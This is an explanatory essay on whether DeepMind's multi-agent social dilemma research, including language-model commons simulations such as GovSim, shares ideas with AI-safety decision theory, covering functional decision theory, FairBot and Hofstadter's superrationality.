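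These results are a poor guide to what language models can do now. Gemma 2 dates from 2024 and was small even then, and Smith and colleagues report that it sometimes produced nothing relevant. The organisers also had only 14 unseen scenarios, and several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the development phase, which suggests they had tuned the agents to the examples.

### Language models in charge of a commons

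Researchers outside DeepMind extended the other main branch of the work, on shared resources, to language models. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month every agent decides how much to catch, and the agents then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the fishery collapses.

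When the lake is full, each agent can safely take 10 tonnes, because the remaining 50 tonnes will double to 100. If each takes 15 instead, 25 tonnes remain, and these grow to 50. If the agents then try to take 15 tonnes each again, they will empty the lake.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models in this and two similar settings, a pasture and a polluted river. Even the best model kept the resource going for the full twelve months in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents could discuss their catches, and Piatti and colleagues found this communication critical to successful cooperation. The agents also did significantly better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone took as much as they did. Melting Pot's test with copies is based on the same idea, but here the agents themselves reason about what would happen.

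GovSim is closer to Ostrom's field studies than DeepMind's commons game was, because its agents can discuss a limit and complain when someone breaks it. But its agents are language models trained on a great deal of text about overfishing and fairness, so a quota they propose may come from that text rather than from anything they worked out in the game. The DeepMind agents of 2017 had no prior training, so researchers could attribute their behavior to the game and the learning rule.

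Letting language models talk to each other does not always fix a group's problems. When Srinivasan and colleagues gave their sepsis teams a group chat, it narrowed the safety gap between teams and single agents for the two strongest models, but not reliably. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model, the gap was only about 1 percentage point to begin with.

### New methods for the old dilemmas

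Some of the newest research still uses the 2017 definitions with little change. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn to reward or penalise one another. They start from greed and fear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and take the idea for their method from Trivers's work on reciprocity. Earlier methods of this kind, including the inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues, depend on settings that suit a particular scale of rewards. These methods failed to keep agents cooperating in a test that changed all the payoffs but kept the same inequalities between them.

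In the new method, DRIVE, an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The first agent then adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with DeepMind's payoffs, if one player keeps defecting on a cooperator, the defector reports a reward of 4. The cooperator has been averaging 0, so it sends back the difference, −4. The two players therefore swap payoffs: the defector ends up with $4-4=0$ and the cooperator with $0+4=4$. When both players make the same move, the difference is zero and their payoffs stay the same.

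| Player's move | Reward if the other cooperates | Reward if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. This stays true if someone doubles every payoff or adds 10 to each, because the agents exchange differences between payoffs, not fixed amounts.

Altmann and colleagues prove that their method makes the incentives favour cooperation in any Prisoner's Dilemma, but they don't claim that learning agents will always end up cooperating. The method also assumes that a defector will report its reward truthfully and then learn from the reduced figure, and a selfish designer would have an incentive to build an agent that did neither. The agenda's questions about binding promises apply here, since the method works only among agents that are somehow committed to the exchange.

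### What Leibo says about alignment

Two recent papers show how Leibo, the 2017 paper's first author, now sees this research. He and his colleagues draw on ideas from outside AI safety in both papers, and in one they dispute an assumption they find in much of the work on alignment.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, ask what makes behaviour suitable in one situation and unsuitable in another, such as a joke that is fine among friends but out of place at work. In their theory, people often choose an action by asking what a person like them would do in a situation like this one, and complete a familiar pattern instead of calculating a reward. This is a large change from the 2017 agents, which only pursued reward. The theory also suits language models, which work by continuing a text.

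In the second paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo and five co-authors criticise what they describe as one-size-fits-all alignment. They trace it to an assumption they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. They doubt this and think AI developers can do without it. They would treat lasting disagreement as normal and design systems that suit their context, that communities can adapt to their own norms, and that keep changing.

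Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for "coherent extrapolated volition" is a well-known example of what they doubt. He suggested that an advanced AI might act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer, to the extent that their wishes converged. The criticism has much less force against less ambitious alignment work that doesn't require ethical agreement, such as getting a model to follow its user's instructions without deceiving them.

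Leibo and his co-authors also recommend polycentric governance, an idea closely associated with Elinor and Vincent Ostrom, in which many overlapping bodies make decisions and no single one is in charge. They say their approach draws on cultural evolution, institutional economics, multi-agent systems and theories of conflict. In the agenda's terms, they want to treat alignment as a horizontal problem between people who disagree as well as a vertical one between a person and a machine.

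The 2025 paper shares the aim of making AI safe, so it is not a rejection of safety research. But Leibo's alternative comes largely from the social sciences that DeepMind's team had drawn on for its commons experiments, which would be surprising if he had learned his approach to cooperation from AI-safety decision theory. This evidence is indirect, because Leibo, the paper's first author, may have changed his mind between 2017 and 2025.

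### What the reference lists record

Comparing reference lists is a rough way to check whether the sources changed. The first row combines the sequential social dilemma paper with the commons study because the paper drew on Prisoner's Dilemma research and the study drew on research about shared resources.

| Work | Axelrod | Ostrom | AI-safety decision theory | 2020 agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
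| DeepMind's two papers of 2017 | Yes | Yes, including work with Janssen | No | Not yet written |
| Leibo and colleagues, 2021 | Yes, two works | Only as Janssen's co-author | No | Yes |
| Trivedi and colleagues, 2024 | No | Yes, a book with Gardner and Walker | No | Yes |

The agenda is the only clear addition. The 2018 study of inequity aversion also came too early to cite it. The Melting Pot paper does cite MIRI's 2014 research agenda on aligning superintelligence, by Soares and Fallenstein, and *Melting Pot 2.0* lists a MIRI report from the same year. MIRI's agenda covers decision theory, but Leibo and colleagues cite it for the side effects that an agent may have on others, not to explain how agents could cooperate.

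The lists can understate or overstate influence. Trivedi and colleagues don't cite Axelrod, but they adopted an evaluation method that the Melting Pot paper had compared with his tournaments. His influence may have become too familiar to need a citation. Ostrom's name appears in all three rows, but in 2021 only because Janssen's team had devised the rule for regrowing apples. Authors also readily cite their own work, and Leibo co-wrote the agenda and the two later papers that cite it.

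A reference list also doesn't show conversations, ideas that researchers tried and dropped, or which works a reviewer asked them to add. If a conversation about updateless decision theory had given the Melting Pot team the idea of testing agents against their own copies, the paper's reference list might still be the same. Drafts, correspondence or the researchers' recollections could show whether this happened.

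## Whether learning agents and AI-safety decision theory share ideas

A conversation about decision theory might have influenced the social dilemma experiments without being cited. If so, it should have left some trace in how the agents decide. The easiest way to look for that trace is to compare learning agents with the agents described in AI-safety decision theory in the same game.

### One Prisoner's Dilemma, worked twice

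An independent learner treats the other player as part of its environment, so in a single round with DeepMind's payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, it faces the same comparison as in the replicator calculation. If the other player cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating earns $3q$ on average and defecting earns $1+3q$, which is always 1 more.

Now take an agent that believes, with probability $p$, that the other's choice will match its own. If it cooperates, it gets 3 when the choices match and 0 when they don't, so it expects $3p$. If it defects, it gets 1 when they match and 4 when they don't, so it expects $p+4(1-p)=4-3p$. It therefore cooperates when

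$$3p > 4-3p, \qquad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{2}{3}$$

| Probability of a match | Expected from cooperating | Expected from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |

Both calculations are special cases of a more general one. Let $c$ be the chance that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and $d$ the chance if the agent defects. The agent expects a payoff of $3c$ from cooperating and $1+3d$ from defecting, so it cooperates if $c-d$ is more than a third. For the independent learner, $c$ and $d$ are equal, so it never cooperates. The two agents use the same payoffs but disagree about whether an agent's own choice is evidence about the other player's.

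However, a learner has no explicit beliefs about $c$ and $d$. It averages the rewards that followed each of its actions. If two identical learners shared the same random numbers, they would always explore at the same moment and in the same way. Each would find that cooperating always brought 3 and defecting always brought 1, so both would learn to cooperate without any theory of copies. Learners normally explore separately, so their actions don't always match, which favours defection. The difference between the two agents therefore lies partly in how researchers train them.

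### How functional decision theory reaches cooperation

The calculation with $p$ belongs to evidential decision theory, under which an agent picks the action it would most like to learn it had taken. Functional decision theory also recommends cooperating with an exact copy, but for a different reason.

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a player and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and know they reason the same way. Each gets \$1,000,000 if both cooperate and \$1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets \$1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. If both follow causal decision theory, both defect and each gets \$1,000.

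A functional agent treats its choice as the output of a function that both players are computing. That function gives the same output in both rooms, so the agent compares only two possibilities: \$1,000,000 if the output is "cooperate" and \$1,000 if it is "defect". With DeepMind's payoffs, it would compare 3 with 1. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* explains that each agent is effectively choosing for both at once. MIRI published it in April 2017, two months after DeepMind's announcement, and still described the theory as newly proposed.

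Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one calculator display 7336 for 6288 + 1048 can be fairly sure what the other will display for the same sum, although no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) later presented the same idea to academic philosophers.

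The functional and evidential arguments recommend different actions when two things are correlated for some other reason. In one imaginary case, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth \$1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth \$1,000,000. An evidential agent refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion isn't computing its decision.

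Newcomb's problem looks similar but has a predictor in place of the lesion. One box visibly holds \$1,000. A predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time has put \$1,000,000 in a second, closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. An agent that takes only the closed box can expect \$990,000, and one that takes both can expect \$11,000. A functional agent takes only the closed box, reasoning that the predictor contains an accurate model of its decision function, which is in effect a twin. The philosopher David Lewis showed in 1979 that the twin dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure.

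Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor responds only to the choice, not to the reasoning behind it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces the disagreement to their assumption that a pattern of behaviour should be judged by how well the agent fares.

It isn't obvious how this would apply to two trained neural networks, which may behave alike because they had similar training, without computing the same function. An evidential agent could use any reliable correlation between them, but a functional agent would first have to work out whether the similarity is more like the calculators or the lesion. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), which studies agents as parts of the world they reason about, mentions the idea of treating exact copies as wholly under one's "logical control".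 It also describes the harder problem of a world with several approximate copies.

### Programs that read each other's code

The twins are assumed to know that they think alike. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces that assumption with something a program could check. Each player is a program that receives the other's source code before the game's only round.

The simplest cooperative program, called CliqueBot in the 2014 paper, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Howard (1988) described this program in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, along with its main weakness, that a few extra spaces in one copy make two copies defect on each other. Running the opponent's code to predict its move is no better, because two programs that did this would simulate each other forever.

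The paper's alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If those axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

The outcome is harder to see when two FairBots play each other. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates, so mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation. Let $A$ stand for "the first FairBot cooperates", $B$ for "the second FairBot cooperates", and $\Box A$ for "there is a proof of $A$". The argument then runs as follows.

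1. The way the programs work gives $\Box A \to B$ and $\Box B \to A$.
2. Anyone who can prove "$A$ and $B$" can prove each part, so $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$.
3. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true", it can prove $S$ itself.
4. The system can therefore prove "$A$ and $B$". Both programs find proofs and cooperate.

Vladimir Slepnev had first proved this result in an unpublished draft. The two programs don't have to be copies, and FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when defecting would earn it one more point. Another program, PrudentBot, also requires a proof, in a slightly stronger system of axioms, that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails this second test. With DeepMind's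 payoffs, the program on the left would score as follows.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot looks best here, but no program does best against every opponent, since anyone can write an opponent that punishes PrudentBot in particular. Barasz and his co-authors acknowledge that their set-up needs a perfectly reliable exchange of code and possibly impractical amounts of computation. They answer "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single round.

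### What a descendant would have inherited

If the social dilemma experiments descended from AI-safety decision theory, their agents should have at least one of its distinctive features: treating the other agent's choice as linked to their own, cooperating without the prospect of later reward or punishment, or having access to the other agent's code.

| Study | Linked choices | Cooperation in a single meeting | Access to code |
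|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues, 2017 | No | No | No, agents see only a picture of nearby squares |
| Perolat and colleagues, 2017 | No | No | No |
| Hughes and colleagues, 2018 | No | Possible, but only by changing the rewards | No, though agents see each other's running totals |
| Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018 | No | No, it depends on later punishment | No, the agent uses policies trained in advance |

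Hughes and colleagues' agents can cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma because they dislike being ahead. With the usual payoffs, a lone defector gets 4 points and the other player gets 0. A guilt weight of $\beta$ reduces the defector's payoff to $4-4\beta$, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating if $\beta$ is above a quarter. Such an agent cooperates with a cooperator it will never meet again. But the guilt changes the payoffs, so the agent is no longer playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The decision theorists instead keep the payoffs and change how the agent reasons.

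Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent comes a little closer to AI-safety decision theory, because it simulates how play would continue after its partner's move. But it uses the simulation to decide when to punish the partner, and cooperation that depends on punishment, like tit for tat's, stops working when there are no later turns.

In the 2017 paper, Leibo and colleagues explicitly rule out linked choices, writing that their agents "do no recursive reasoning about one another's learning". For researchers who want to drop this simplification, they point to a 2016 study of joint intentions by Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, presented at a cognitive science conference. If they had drawn on decision theory, they would most naturally have said so here, but they cite nothing on Newcomb's problem, superrationality or program equilibrium anywhere in the paper.

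DeepMind's researchers could have come across such work. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) records that a version of the FairBot paper appeared at a workshop on multi-agent interaction at AAAI-14, a large AI conference, three years before DeepMind's announcement. By October 2016, at least one group had combined independent learners with Newcomb's problem. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) treats a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma between deep-sea robots as equivalent to Newcomb's problem, though its agents learn by trial and error without knowing the structure of the problem. That paper's absence from DeepMind's references means little because it came out so late, but the FairBot paper came out early enough for its absence to mean something.

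A borrowed idea can change a good deal in use and need not keep all three features. But if it keeps none of them, only the Prisoner's Dilemma remains, and DeepMind had many other sources for that.

### Hofstadter's two columns

The Prisoner's Dilemma is older than either tradition. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it. If both traditions took the game from the same literature, that would explain much of their resemblance. Two columns Douglas Hofstadter wrote for *Scientific American* in 1983 show how close the relevant ideas were.

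Hofstadter (1983) introduced readers to Axelrod's tournaments in May, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. In June he turned to the one-round game. He had written to ask twenty friends for a single choice each, which would count against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators would get \$3 each and two defectors \$1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator would get \$5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would get \$57 if all twenty cooperated and \$19 if all defected.

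Hofstadter (1985), who reprinted the column in *Metamagical Themas*, thought the right answer was to cooperate. He argued that if reasoning alone determines the right choice, that choice must be the same for everyone, just as two schoolchildren who have never met will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13. All rational players will therefore choose the same way, and each does better if they all cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason like this and count on one another to do the same.

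Fourteen of Hofstadter's friends defected, earning \$43 each, and six cooperated, earning \$15 each. Most of the cooperators had reasons other than Hofstadter's, and one had tossed a coin. Axelrod defected because he saw no reason to cooperate without repetition. Hofstadter agreed that the lessons of Axelrod's tournaments did not apply to a single round, and he had chosen that format for this reason.

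Hofstadter also checked whether superrational players might do better by choosing at random. If both players in a pair cooperate with probability $p$, each can expect $1+3p-p^2$ with his payoffs, which is highest when $p$ is 1. With DeepMind's payoffs the figure is

$$3p^2+4p(1-p)+(1-p)^2 = 1+2p$$

This is also the average payoff in the replicator calculation for a population in which a share $p$ cooperates. A superrational player picks the $p$ that maximizes this average, whereas under the replicator equation it falls to its minimum.

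### The case for a common source

Howard's 1988 paper explicitly draws on both sides of the subject, which is better evidence of a connection than a shared columnist. He credits Axelrod with the idea of having programs play games in place of people, and the economist Ken Binmore with the idea of letting players recognise the type of opponent they face. He traces the argument that similar players should cooperate in a single round to Anatol Rapoport, who made it in 1966, and cites Hofstadter for a more recent statement of it.

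Howard then imagines a tournament like Axelrod's, but with single rounds between programs that can read each other. He enters five constant defectors and five copies of his self-recognising program, with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1. Each defector scores 9, while each copy scores 13, with 2 points from each of the other four copies and 1 from each defector. He borrows evolutionary stability from Maynard Smith to argue that a few invaders could not displace a population of such programs. He also finds a precedent in Axelrod's tournament, where J. Graaskamp's entry tried to recognise its twin from the first 56 moves of a match.

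*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* takes Howard's program as one of its starting points, so there is a documented path from Axelrod through Howard to the decision theorists, although none of the paper's twenty references is to Axelrod. The paper also cites Hofstadter and opens with Rapoport's argument for cooperating. The editor of an online copy of Hofstadter's columns says that superrationality also partly inspired timeless and updateless decision theory.

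On the learning-agent side, Leibo and colleagues cite both Axelrod and Rapoport, so Rapoport, who submitted tit for tat, is an early source for both traditions. This connection is easy to overstate, since Howard reports that Rapoport did not strongly press his argument for cooperating in a single round and later favoured a different solution.

### Whether a shared example makes two theories related

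Biologists, economists, political scientists and computer scientists all use the Prisoner's Dilemma, so sharing it does not make two theories related. By that standard, nearly every theory of cooperation would be related, and we would learn little about DeepMind in particular.

Similar distinctions appear in work with no direct connection. In a postscript to his June column, Hofstadter describes a game devised by his friend Bob Wolf. If nobody presses a button, everyone gets \$1,000. If anyone does, those who pressed it get \$100 and the rest get nothing. Hofstadter says that the temptation in the Prisoner's Dilemma comes from hoping the other player will choose differently, while in Wolf's game it comes from fearing this. That is close to the 2017 paper's distinction between greed and fear, and the two-player version of Wolf's game meets DeepMind's criteria for a Stag Hunt. However, Leibo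 and colleagues took their formulation from Macy and Flache rather than from Hofstadter.

A close match between two results does not prove that one came from the other. Howard and R. Preston McAfee independently found the self-recognising program and applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma. McAfee did so first, in an unpublished 1984 article that Howard learned of when his own paper was about to go to press.

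DeepMind's experiments and AI-safety decision theory share very little beyond what was already in their common source. Both groups of researchers ask how selfish agents might come to cooperate. DeepMind's researchers look for the answer in repeated experience, while the decision theorists look for it in what an agent can infer about others who reason as it does. Their common source explains why they start from the same puzzle, but "parallel invention" slightly overstates the likeness, since the two groups did not invent the same thing.

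### Where the two traditions have met

Some later researchers have deliberately combined learning or evolution with decision theory. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) had functional agents compete with causal and evidential ones in an evolutionary simulation, and reports that the functional agents performed well. The experiment applied a method from the tradition of Axelrod and Maynard Smith to agents from MIRI's work on decision theory.

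Bell and colleagues brought Newcomb's problem into reinforcement learning in 2021. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that Bell and colleagues' environments can respond to what an agent would have done if its latest observation had been different. It extends this to environments that respond to what the agent would do after an entirely different history. In one of them, the environment uses a copy of the agent to work out how the agent would behave if it had never received a reward.

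Ordinary learners have trouble in such environments. Suppose a predictor cooperates with the same probability as the learner's policy, but draws its move separately. On any given turn, defecting still gives the learner 1 more than cooperating. A learner that compares its average reward from each action will therefore drift towards defection and an average reward of 1, although always cooperating would have given it 3. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes up the same problem, arguing that causal and evidential agents both model the environment incorrectly in Newcomb's problem.

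Another group of papers replaces source code with a measure of similarity. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), led by Caspar Oesterheld, each player sees a number that measures how different the two players' policies are. A typical policy is to cooperate if the difference is below a threshold and defect if it is above. If one player switches to always defecting, the difference rises, the other player defects too, and the player who switched gets 1 point instead of 3. Under some assumptions, this cooperation lasts only if both players are following the part of their policies meant for similar opponents. Otherwise, they play an ordinary equilibrium of the underlying game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection.

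*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) applies similarity signals to language models and reports that these signals can induce cooperation. It also defines an equilibrium in which a player who considers changing strategy expects each of the other players to make the same change with probability $b$. With DeepMind's payoffs, a player who abandons mutual cooperation can expect $b+4(1-b)=4-3b$, so cooperation is stable if $b$ is at least a third. In the general calculation, $c-d$ had to exceed the same threshold. The paper also proves that one symmetric two-player game has no such equilibrium for any $b$ strictly between 0 and 1.

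*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google, is the most ambitious attempt to join the two traditions. It starts with the instability that arises when several agents learn at once. Leibo and colleagues accepted this instability as realistic, but Meulemans and colleagues think it shows a flaw in the usual learning methods, because the agent adjusts to past conditions that no longer hold.

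Meulemans and colleagues' agents instead predict the future, including their own actions. Each agent keeps a range of hypotheses about the whole world, including itself, and updates them as it learns. In some of these hypotheses, another agent works in a similar way, so the agent's own choice is evidence about what the other will do. The agent reasons evidentially, so it cooperates with an exact copy of itself. Meulemans and colleagues also argue for taking similarity seriously from the start, because an agent that favours simple hypotheses will favour worlds with similar agents, where one short description can cover both.

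It is difficult to ensure that each agent's hypotheses include the other's actual policy. If the first agent adds the second's policy to its list, its own best policy may change. The second agent must then revise its list, which may change its policy in turn, and this can continue without end. Meulemans and colleagues construct a set of hypotheses wide enough to contain the agents that use it. They build on reflective oracles, a mathematical device from 2015 work by Benja Fallenstein and others. Fallenstein also co-wrote the FairBot paper.

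This shows AI-safety decision theory influencing multi-agent learning, eight years after Gathering. The introduction cites Hofstadter, Howard, the FairBot paper, Critch and Oesterheld as earlier work on cooperation between similar or transparent agents, and Dafoe and colleagues on why mixed motives matter, but it doesn't mention sequential social dilemmas. The paper's main claims are also theoretical claims about idealised agents, not based on experiments in worlds like Gathering or Harvest. Program equilibrium has reached multi-agent research in a similar way. For example, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) works through FairBot's proof of cooperation in an appendix.

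For now, these papers look more like a separate branch than a late influence on social dilemma research. They start from a single-round game between agents that know something about each other's reasoning, and several of them involve Oesterheld or build on his work. Recent research that starts from DeepMind's dilemmas has moved towards conversation between language models and better ways for agents to reward one another. The branches would join if, for example, researchers entered an agent in Melting Pot that decided whether to cooperate with unfamiliar agents by judging how similar they were to itself.
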